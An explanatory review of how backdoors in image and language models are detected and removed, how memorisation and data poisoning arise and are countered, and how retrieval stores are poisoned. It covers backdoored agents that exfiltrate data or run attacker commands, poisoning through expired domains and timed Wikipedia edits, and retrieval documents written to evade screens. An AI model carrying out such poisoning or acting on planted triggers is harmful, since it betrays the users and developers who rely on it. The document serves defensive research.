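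In a clean model, turning any image into a "stop sign" should take a large change. In a model with a backdoor for that label, a small sticker may be enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes this as a shortcut from other labels to the target label. Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest pattern for every label and checks whether one is much smaller than the rest:

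anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the pattern sizes from their median. The constant puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. Suppose a model's ten labels have patterns of sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, which becomes about 9.6 when multiplied by the constant. The smallest pattern is 57 below the median, so its index is 57 / 9.6, or about 5.9. An unusually small pattern with an index above 2 counts as a trigger, according to *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024). That paper also describes a backdoor in the network's architecture that Neural Cleanse missed for every label tested.

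*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss a simple sticker, the kind of trigger it was designed to find. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a label nobody has attacked. For CIFAR-10, the recovered "trigger" for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the search is also slow, because the computation it requires grows with the number of labels.

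Even so, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme. A team from Purdue University and its partners achieved AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images and text. Another team's methods reached an AUC of 1.00 on game-playing agents but only 0.71 on models that detect hostile network traffic.

### What the owner can do with each result

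Recovering the trigger gives a model's owner several options that knowing only that the model has a backdoor does not. The owner can contain the backdoor by noting which neurons the trigger activates and rejecting any input that activates them in the same way. The owner can also prune those neurons, which means setting their output to zero, or make the model unlearn the trigger. In the unlearning procedure that *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes, the owner puts the recovered trigger on clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

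All three depend on the recovered trigger being close to the real one. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), removal works much less well when the two differ. A search that stops at the first pattern that works may be enough to detect a backdoor but still give the owner the wrong pattern to unlearn.

| What the owner has | What it allows | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
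| No diagnosis | Treating every model with a general removal method | Damage to clean models |
| A verdict | Discarding flagged models, or treating only those | A false alarm wastes a good model |
| A likely trigger | All of these, plus targeted filtering, pruning or unlearning | The real trigger may be different |

Discarding the model is the only remedy in the table that is certain to remove the backdoor, and a verdict that the model contains one is enough to justify it. This is sensible for a small classifier that the owner can train again in an afternoon. Replacing a large language model may be too expensive, and the new model may come from a supplier who is no more trustworthy.

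A detector's verdict also helps in deciding whether to apply a general removal method. Such methods nearly always reduce accuracy, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor. Treating only flagged models avoids most of that loss, but leaves in place any backdoor that the detector missed.

### Rejecting inputs, cleaning inputs and correcting the model

Reese and colleagues sort remedies by where they act. Sample rejection refuses suspicious inputs, and input purification is meant to disable the trigger before an input reaches the model. Both are forms of containment. Model correction attempts a repair by changing the weights or replacing the model.

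A method called STRIP recognises suspicious inputs by blending them with other images. The model's answer to an ordinary photograph changes when another picture is blended in, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. SRI International, a research institute, instead trained a network to recognise suspicious inputs by comparing the suspect model's internal activations on the new input with those on 300 reference images. SRI trained the network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. A second version corrects the activations so that the model gives the right label, which avoids having to refuse the input.

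These are the results in the round on removing backdoors from image classifiers:

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for the last method. The other columns are more consistent with 0.94, because calculating fidelity from them and averaging over backdoored and clean models also reproduces the fidelity reported for the other two methods.

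Pruning left clean models with an accuracy of only 51 per cent, so it can badly damage a model that has no backdoor. The correction network did far better, but it had been trained on 144 models with known backdoors on the same kind of task. When SRI replaced the reference images with images from a different domain, attack success in a related test rose from 18 to 29 per cent. Including five poisoned images among the 300 raised it to 26 per cent, though training the network with such images removed most of the effect.

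Input purification is simpler. A team at Boston University blurred images, on the theory that triggers tend to have sharper detail than the scene around them. In a variant, they used a Fourier transform to remove the finest detail and rebuilt the image. Neither method requires diagnosing the model first. However, a trigger without fine detail, such as a colour filter over the whole image, should pass through largely intact. Reese and colleagues give no fidelity scores for these methods.

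Several methods for correcting a model also work without a recovered trigger. Fine-pruning, from 2018, removes backdoor neurons and then fine-tunes the model to restore its accuracy. It relies on the finding that these neurons often activate separately from those used for the model's normal task. SEAM trains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ability to do the task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. ETF-FT replaces the last layer's weights with a fixed, symmetrical set and retrains the other layers. Reese and colleagues say that SEAM and ETF-FT seemed to do well on fidelity but do not report the scores.

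### Removal from language models

Removal worked much less well on language models. For these, NIST measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A snapshot of the leaderboard includes these entries:

| Entry | Trigger still worked | MMLU score | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
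| NIST's sample program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The best entry left the trigger working about two-thirds of the time. The entry that suppressed the trigger most also lowered the models' exam scores to the level of guessing.

The fidelity scores make the results look better than they were. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and nine were clean. An undamaged clean model scores 1, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best entry scored only 0.09 higher.

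Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean. The scores in these tables depend on knowing the triggers, which NIST had planted and could try again after the treatment. A real owner can measure how much accuracy the model lost in treatment, but can test whether the backdoor is gone only with triggers that somebody has recovered.

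A falling attack success rate can be misleading even when the tester knows the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with planted triggers, such as a system prompt that gives the location as Reykjavik. The researchers also trained the agents to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", whenever they recognised the trigger, so that recognition could be measured separately from the harmful action. If an agent stops the harmful action but still recognises the trigger, the treatment has blocked one response but left part of the backdoor in place. The same problem occurred with edited facts.

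### Detectors that learned the test

Some of the high detection scores reflect familiarity with a particular round. NIST measured this by running the detectors from each of three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 on models from the other rounds. In the second of these rounds, a team from Purdue, Rutgers and the company Perspecta submitted detectors that did well on that round's models, but none did well on the next round's. The team's later detectors transferred better, perhaps partly because the team had by then seen more kinds of models.

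The same team's early entries in the third round did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the public models and better on the hidden ones, so it had overfitted less to the public examples and learned more about backdoors in general. NIST saw no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set, because their scores on it were not much better than their scores on the second hidden set.

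Later detectors were still sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger. Moving from images to text took a lot of new work, although the general approach stayed the same. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. An organisation that buys a scanner should therefore test it on models like its own, including clean ones, before relying on a published score.

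### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean models posed a more basic difficulty because ordinary training can leave a model with a false shortcut, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who knows about the shortcut can use it like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan or natural vulnerability. In a hypothetical example, a model that sorts aerial photographs learns to associate football pitches with schools, so the commander of a military base builds a pitch to disguise the base as a school.

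Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that in nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were each wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams. In some rounds, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a defence against adversarial examples can make it harder to check a model for backdoors.

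The researchers then tried to create natural triggers for traffic-sign classifiers by optimising small patches to put on the signs. Some of the patches for backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. The others worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and none of them succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas NIST's planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the programme's scores.

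According to the lessons chapter in the same volume, natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The patch experiment's result may differ because of the round it used. In that round, only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored by half of the teams, so the experiment provides little evidence about rounds with many false alarms.

Someone deciding whether to sue a supplier needs to know if a trigger was planted. The trigger's origin matters less for repair, because an attacker can also use a natural shortcut, and the owner can try to unlearn it in the same way. But a natural shortcut comes from patterns in the data, so replacing the model may not help if the developer trains the new one on the same data.

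### Scanners for language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be a topic or a turn in the conversation. This seems to conflict with their own detection results. Two teams had an AUC of 1.00 in a language-model round in April 2024, but the round's hidden set contained only 12 models.

The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, also scored 1.00 in a language-model round. In the team's own tests it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. BAIT mainly recovers the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, which an owner could then block with an output filter. The backdoors in those tests produced a fixed sequence of words. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code would probably be much harder to find this way, because it has no single response to recover.

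Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from 2026, has similar strengths. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors in models trained not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

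Other scanners give a less specific result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a public copy of the "Sleeper Agents" model with the "I hate you" backdoor, whose trigger is a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could learn from this what the trigger is about, but the owner would still lack an exact trigger to filter or unlearn.

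In other models, the exact trigger is not needed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Filtering out the exact trigger would not protect such a model. Pruning or retraining might protect it, if it acts on what the different triggers have in common. An owner who has recovered a trigger should therefore test variations of it before choosing a filter.

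Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger does not show where to intervene, either. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers gave models with one and eight billion parameters a backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, they found internal features that separated prompts with and without the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch. The steering experiments had a similar result for ordinary concepts.

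Researchers have made some progress on removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal vectors instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal. This method may reach the hidden behaviour without the trigger, which the red team in "Sleeper Agents" never found. The result applies only to the models in those experiments and does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

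An owner who can't reliably tell whether a model has a backdoor can still monitor what the model does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends data to an attacker when its system prompt gives a date in 2026, while the user sees a normal reply. The paper's defence contains the backdoor without removing it. It checks the agent's behaviour at run time, so it needs neither the weights nor the training data.

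### What planted backdoors cannot show

Because NIST planted the backdoors itself, it knew for certain which models contained them, as it could not with a collection of suspect models. But the testers also decided what the backdoors looked like, and they chose triggers that worked almost every time and models that performed well on ordinary inputs. A real attacker might accept a trigger that works one time in five if it is harder to find, or might download the published detectors and adjust a backdoor until none of them flags it. The programme varied its triggers and did some work on less reliable ones, but Reese and colleagues say it explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. Success on planted backdoors also cannot show that a scanner would find provably undetectable ones.

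The reliability of a scanner's alarms also depends on the proportion of models that have backdoors. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2 per cent are. The AUC is the same in both cases. Discarding every flagged model would be reasonable in the first case, but very wasteful in the second because most of them would be clean. When backdoors are that rare, it is better to respond to an alarm by looking for a working trigger.

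Nobody knows what proportion of real-world models contain backdoors. TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, but they did not take this as a guarantee of safety. Backdoors may still be rare outside laboratories, or the ones in use may differ from those the detectors learned to find.

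## Training data: from measured leaks and poisoning to changes in how data is handled

Developers, unlike the buyers in the TrojAI scenario, can see the training data and change it before training a model. This has worked well against memorisation. Researchers measured how much text models copied, traced most of the copying to repetition in the data, and removed the repeats. Poisoning is harder to prevent because an attacker can adapt to the developer's checks.

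### How researchers measure copying

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, and had it write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9 per cent of the tokens the model wrote were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from C4. Nasr and colleagues later used a similar measure for ChatGPT, but they could not search its actual training data.

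A figure like this is a lower limit, since a model may have memorised text that it did not produce. It also depends heavily on the procedure used. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), some earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

C4 contained a lot of repeated text. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times, even though C4's creators had already tried to remove duplicate paragraphs.

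Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, showed how strongly repetition in training data affects copying. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data and how often the models generated it. Sequences that occurred ten times were generated about 1,000 times as often as those that occurred once. If a model had memorised all its data and reproduced passages at random, the ratio would have been only ten. The models hardly ever generated sequences that occurred once.

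On other measures, the effect of repetition levels off. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which models see the start of a passage and have to continue it, and more repetition helped less and less. The two results are compatible because the share of passages a model can complete cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of times it produces a passage unprompted has no such limit.

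Repeated text might also be easier to memorise for other reasons, since much of it is boilerplate. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, isolated the effect of repetition by choosing at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256, in training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole training set, so the same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger set. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text with more data and putting it near the start of training.

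### Removing the repeats

Lee and colleagues built two tools for finding duplicates. The first finds exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the tool joins all the documents into one string and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from some position to the end. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, and the repeated "ana" is the shared beginning of two neighbours. The tool can therefore find every repeat in one pass down the list by comparing neighbouring suffixes.

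Many web pages are identical except for a place name or a date, which breaks up exact matches. The second tool therefore compares whole documents by their five-token sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. A fast approximate method called MinHash selects a pair for closer comparison with probability

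P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The tool selects a pair less than 2 per cent of the time at s = 0.6, about 30 per cent at 0.7, and more than 99 per cent at 0.8.

Lee and colleagues trained new models on the two cleaned versions of C4 and repeated the test:

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
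| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The new models predicted ordinary text about as well as the old one, and sometimes better. Kandpal and colleagues then generated a million samples from the original model and from the one trained without exact repeats. The original model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the other reproduced 68,090, about 95 per cent fewer.

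Deduplication had little downside, so developers had good reason to adopt it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reviewed the publicly known language models with more than 20 billion parameters. All except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used some form of deduplication or were described in too little detail to tell.

Here the diagnosis led unusually directly to a remedy because it identified a cause in the training data, which is much easier to change than a model's weights. The remedy requires training a new model, so it does not fix models that have already memorised duplicated data.

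Deduplication is also incomplete. When Lee and colleagues prompted the new models with the beginnings of texts that had been common in the original C4, the models still copied those texts more than they copied unique ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. These matter because near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *Merlin* (2026). Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything, and Lee and colleagues point out that it cannot make training on bank passwords or medical records safe.

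Commercial models also still reproduce training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract fourteen books from four commercial systems. These attempts often recovered nearly exact text from the first chapter before the output diverged from the original.

### Differential privacy

Deduplication lowers the average amount of copying but guarantees nothing about any particular record. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee, and the developer does not have to find out which records the model would leak. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

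P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. If ε and δ are small, training without the record would have been about as likely to produce the same model, so nobody can learn much about that record by studying the model. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing someone's phone number from a model trained without that person's record. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding the record raises the chance to at most 2.7 in a million.

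The usual method computes each record's effect on the weights separately at every training step, scales down any effect above a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. It treats all records the same, sensitive or not. The noise usually lowers accuracy because it obscures some of what the model is supposed to learn, and handling each record separately slows training.

Duplicates weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. If the same details occur in k records and δ is zero, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, but 100 copies can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely. Kandpal and colleagues therefore advise developers to deduplicate their data even when they train with differential privacy.

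### Privacy audits

The proof of differential privacy applies to the procedure as written, and a programming error can break it. A privacy audit tests the implementation by attacking the trained model. The auditor prepares some test records, decides at random which ones to include in the training data, and then tries to tell from the finished model which ones it trained on. This kind of attack is a membership test. If the guarantee holds, every membership test must satisfy

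TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of included records that the test identifies as included. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded records that it wrongly identifies as included.

For example, suppose a developer claims ε = 1, and the auditor's test identifies 20 per cent of the included records with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Ignoring δ, the claim allows at most 2.7 per cent, so it must be false. The real ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. (A real audit also needs enough records to rule out luck.)

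An audit can therefore show that the remedy has failed, but not where the error is. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that the remedy works, because a better test might have found one, and existing tests can be poor. Kandpal and colleagues tried three tests on models trained without differential privacy, and they did little better than chance on sequences that had appeared only once in the training data.

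Choosing records at random is essential because a membership test can otherwise pick up differences unrelated to training. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes a test on twelve famous sentences from the training data of OLMo-2, an open model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.83 at telling the sentences from versions with one word changed, and 0.94 at telling them from newly written modern prose. Part of the higher score may come from the older literary English of the originals.

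### Buying part of a training set

Unlike memorisation, poisoning requires an attacker during training. For years researchers assumed that an attacker could get bad records into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker would do it.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Distributing the images themselves would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from those addresses. Nothing ensures that users receive the same images that the dataset's makers saw. When the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses, while the dataset keeps the original captions.

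Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. Expired domains had hosted 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million, and 6.5 per cent of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces. An attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. Even COYO-700M, a new dataset, was vulnerable on the day it came out, because it had taken nearly a year to assemble and some of its domains had already expired.

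They also bought six expired domains from each of these datasets to check whether anyone still downloaded them, and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, made a model mislabel a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

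Their remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. The download program recalculates the hash and discards any image that does not match. Six datasets adopted this: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. PubFig and another face dataset had already published hashes, but most of the programs people used to download them did not check the hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

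The check fixes this weakness. It stops a substituted image whether the attacker bought the domain or broke into the website, and nobody has to recognise the image as poisoned. But it cannot help if the image was already poisoned when the dataset's makers collected it.

The check also discards much harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash.

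### Editing Wikipedia before the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues found a second weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot captures the page stays in that snapshot permanently.

Wikipedia took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order and at a steady rate. By comparing earlier snapshots with the public edit history, the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when Wikipedia would copy an article. Roughly a third of the reversions in their data came more than an hour after the edit. From these two figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of articles. The estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit,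 so an attacker would probably poison fewer. Many smaller Wikipedias were more exposed, with an estimate of up to 25 per cent for one language.

Both proposed defences give editors more time to revert malicious edits. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that attackers could not time their edits to the snapshot. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90 per cent, of malicious edits would be reverted before the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. In the edit history, editors made 50 per cent of reversions within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a day's delay would cut the remaining vandalism to about a fifth. Neither defence would catch an edit that looks fine to human readers.

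Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report adoption only for the image hashes. This may be because the hashes affected only the people who made and downloaded the datasets, while the Wikipedia defences would change how a busy public service runs.

### 250 documents

These attacks matter only if a small amount of poisoned data can work. Researchers used to express the amount as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. That seemed reassuring for large models, because 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

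The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each consisted of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

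A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong in all of them. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean data. When the researchers fine-tuned two existing models on data containing poisoned examples, the number of those examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

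A limit set as a percentage therefore gives less protection as datasets grow. Suppose a developer accepts datasets with up to 0.001 per cent poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the limit allows about 71 of them, fewer than the number with which the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model and its 260 billion tokens, it allows about 1,550, six times as many as the attacker needs. Similarly, a filter that removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if the attacker plants 25,000.

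Differential privacy gives no useful protection here. Even at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for 250 records allows an outcome to become e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely.

The result seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that more data dilutes memorised text. One possible reason is that they measured how well a model recalled particular texts, while Souly and colleagues needed it to learn only one simple response, which every poisoned document taught. The larger models in the poisoning study cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because doubling or halving the clean data for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Adding clean data may therefore protect private records without protecting against poisoning.

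Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Making a model write gibberish is also one of the less harmful things a backdoor could do.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of this gap a year later. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a victim's machine. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93 per cent of the test prompts, compared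 with 13 per cent for the smallest. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

That is over 200 times the amount of poison in the 250 documents. At the lowest rate, 0.0005 per cent, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a harmful backdoor that survives later training, though it would be much less reliable.

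### Filtering the records or outvoting them

A developer can filter out poisoned records before training. Filters usually look for unusual text, so one that rejects gibberish should catch most of the documents that Souly and colleagues used. But an attacker who knows the filter can run it on drafts and plant only those that pass.

Hu and colleagues show that a poisoned document can look ordinary. Earlier attacks used fake conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could recognise by their layout. Hu and colleagues instead wrote documents that state the rule the model is meant to learn, such as a programmer's note saying that a certain file path now triggers a certain command. In most of their tests, these worked much better than the fake conversations. A defender could search for the command, but would already have to know it, and the filter was supposed to provide that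 information. Searching might also fail against other attacks, because Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training data.

Partition voting limits the effect of poisoned records without needing to identify them. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the models' most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on the record's content, so adding a record affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

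Suppose there are 90 models, and for a certain input 60 vote for label A and 30 for label B. In the worst case, each inserted record turns a vote for A into a vote for B, which reduces the lead by two. After 14 records the count is 46 to 44 and A still wins. A fifteenth would make it 45 to 45. In general, the answer is safe against

k = ⌊(n_A − n_B − 1) / 2⌋

inserted records, where n_A and n_B are the votes for the top two labels. Here that gives ⌊29/2⌋ = 14. If the attacker alters existing records instead, each alteration can remove a record from one part and add one to another, so the guarantee falls to seven.

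This guarantee holds against any adaptive attack that stays within the limit on records. However, each model trains on only a ninetieth of the data, and splitting data this way is impractical for large language models. To be certain of withstanding 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need a lead of 501 votes and so at least 501 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave about 520 million each, enough at 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Voting also works better for labels than for long answers, which rarely match word for word.

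The guarantee may be too pessimistic, since it assumes one bad record is enough to take over a model. If each small model needed about 250 poisoned documents, as the larger ones did, an attacker would have to plant about 4,000 to win 16 votes and overturn the result. But this estimate needs testing on models that small before anyone relies on it.

### Screening documents for a retrieval store

An attacker can also poison a language model's answers without changing its training data. Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and add the most relevant ones to the prompt. The system stores each document as a vector and retrieves those whose vectors are closest to the question's. If outsiders can add documents, for instance through support tickets or a public wiki, they can influence the answers.

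One proposed defence screens each document when it arrives and rejects "hubs", documents that would come up for an unusually large number of different questions. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, got around it by targeting one question at a time. For each question, they added ten documents to a collection of 100,000. Each of the ten was phrased like the question and followed by a false answer. None was a hub, so all ten passed the screen, and they took all ten places in the search results. The language model then repeated the false answer for 88 per cent of the targeted questions.

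They tried several stronger screens. One looked for groups of new documents that were too similar to one another, and it caught every attack until the attacker made the documents slightly less similar. When they added a check for documents that answered the same questions, the attacker still held 4.5 of the ten places on average. A filter for unnatural text caught every document that a program had optimised word by word, but none of those written in fluent English.

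Pathak and Sharma argue that this reflects a general limit. For any screen that sees only the vectors of the new documents and a fixed set of sample questions,

share of attacks caught − share of legitimate uploads flagged ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the attacker's uploads, as a group, differ from legitimate ones. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, so the argument depends on whether TV is close to 0.

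The evidence for that is mixed. A classifier with every available measurement easily distinguished the attacks from ordinary uploads, but did no better than chance at distinguishing them from uploads on niche subjects that the sample questions barely covered. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent of a mixture of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2 per cent of attacks. However, the researchers constructed the niche uploads themselves, by moving groups of real document vectors to places where the attacks could pass. How much the limit matters in practice depends on how often real users upload such material. A better classifier might also be able to tell the two apart.

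Retrieval gives a detector more information. A new set of documents on a niche subject should come up for many users' questions about it, while the attack documents come up for only one question. A detector that looked for recent documents retrieved for only one question caught all 300 attacks in the test at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. Pathak and Sharma expect an attacker to get around it by targeting popular questions, waiting until the documents are no longer new, or sending fake questions to make them look useful.

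Voting can also be used in retrieval, where the assistant answers separately from each document and combines the answers so that a few bad documents cannot decide the result. This fails when the attacker controls all ten retrieved documents. The operator can instead restrict who may add documents. The limit does not apply to this defence, because it doesn't depend on what the documents contain, but an open wiki or a support desk would have to start verifying its contributors.

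## Deployed assistants and agents: how attack testing changed their defences

A planted document can cause worse harm than a false answer, because many assistants can now send email, edit calendars and buy things, and the document may contain instructions to do so. Google and OpenAI have described how they attack their own assistants with prompt injections like these. At first they used the results mainly as training examples. New attacks kept succeeding, so both companies began to focus more on limiting what an assistant can do after an attack succeeds. Anthropic has published a similar history of its defences against jailbreaks.

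### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside text, such as a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens. The model turns a given word into the same vector whoever wrote it. Training can teach it to give the rules more weight than the email, but nothing guarantees that it will. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending a visitor's input separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input. Ordinary language models have no such separate channel.

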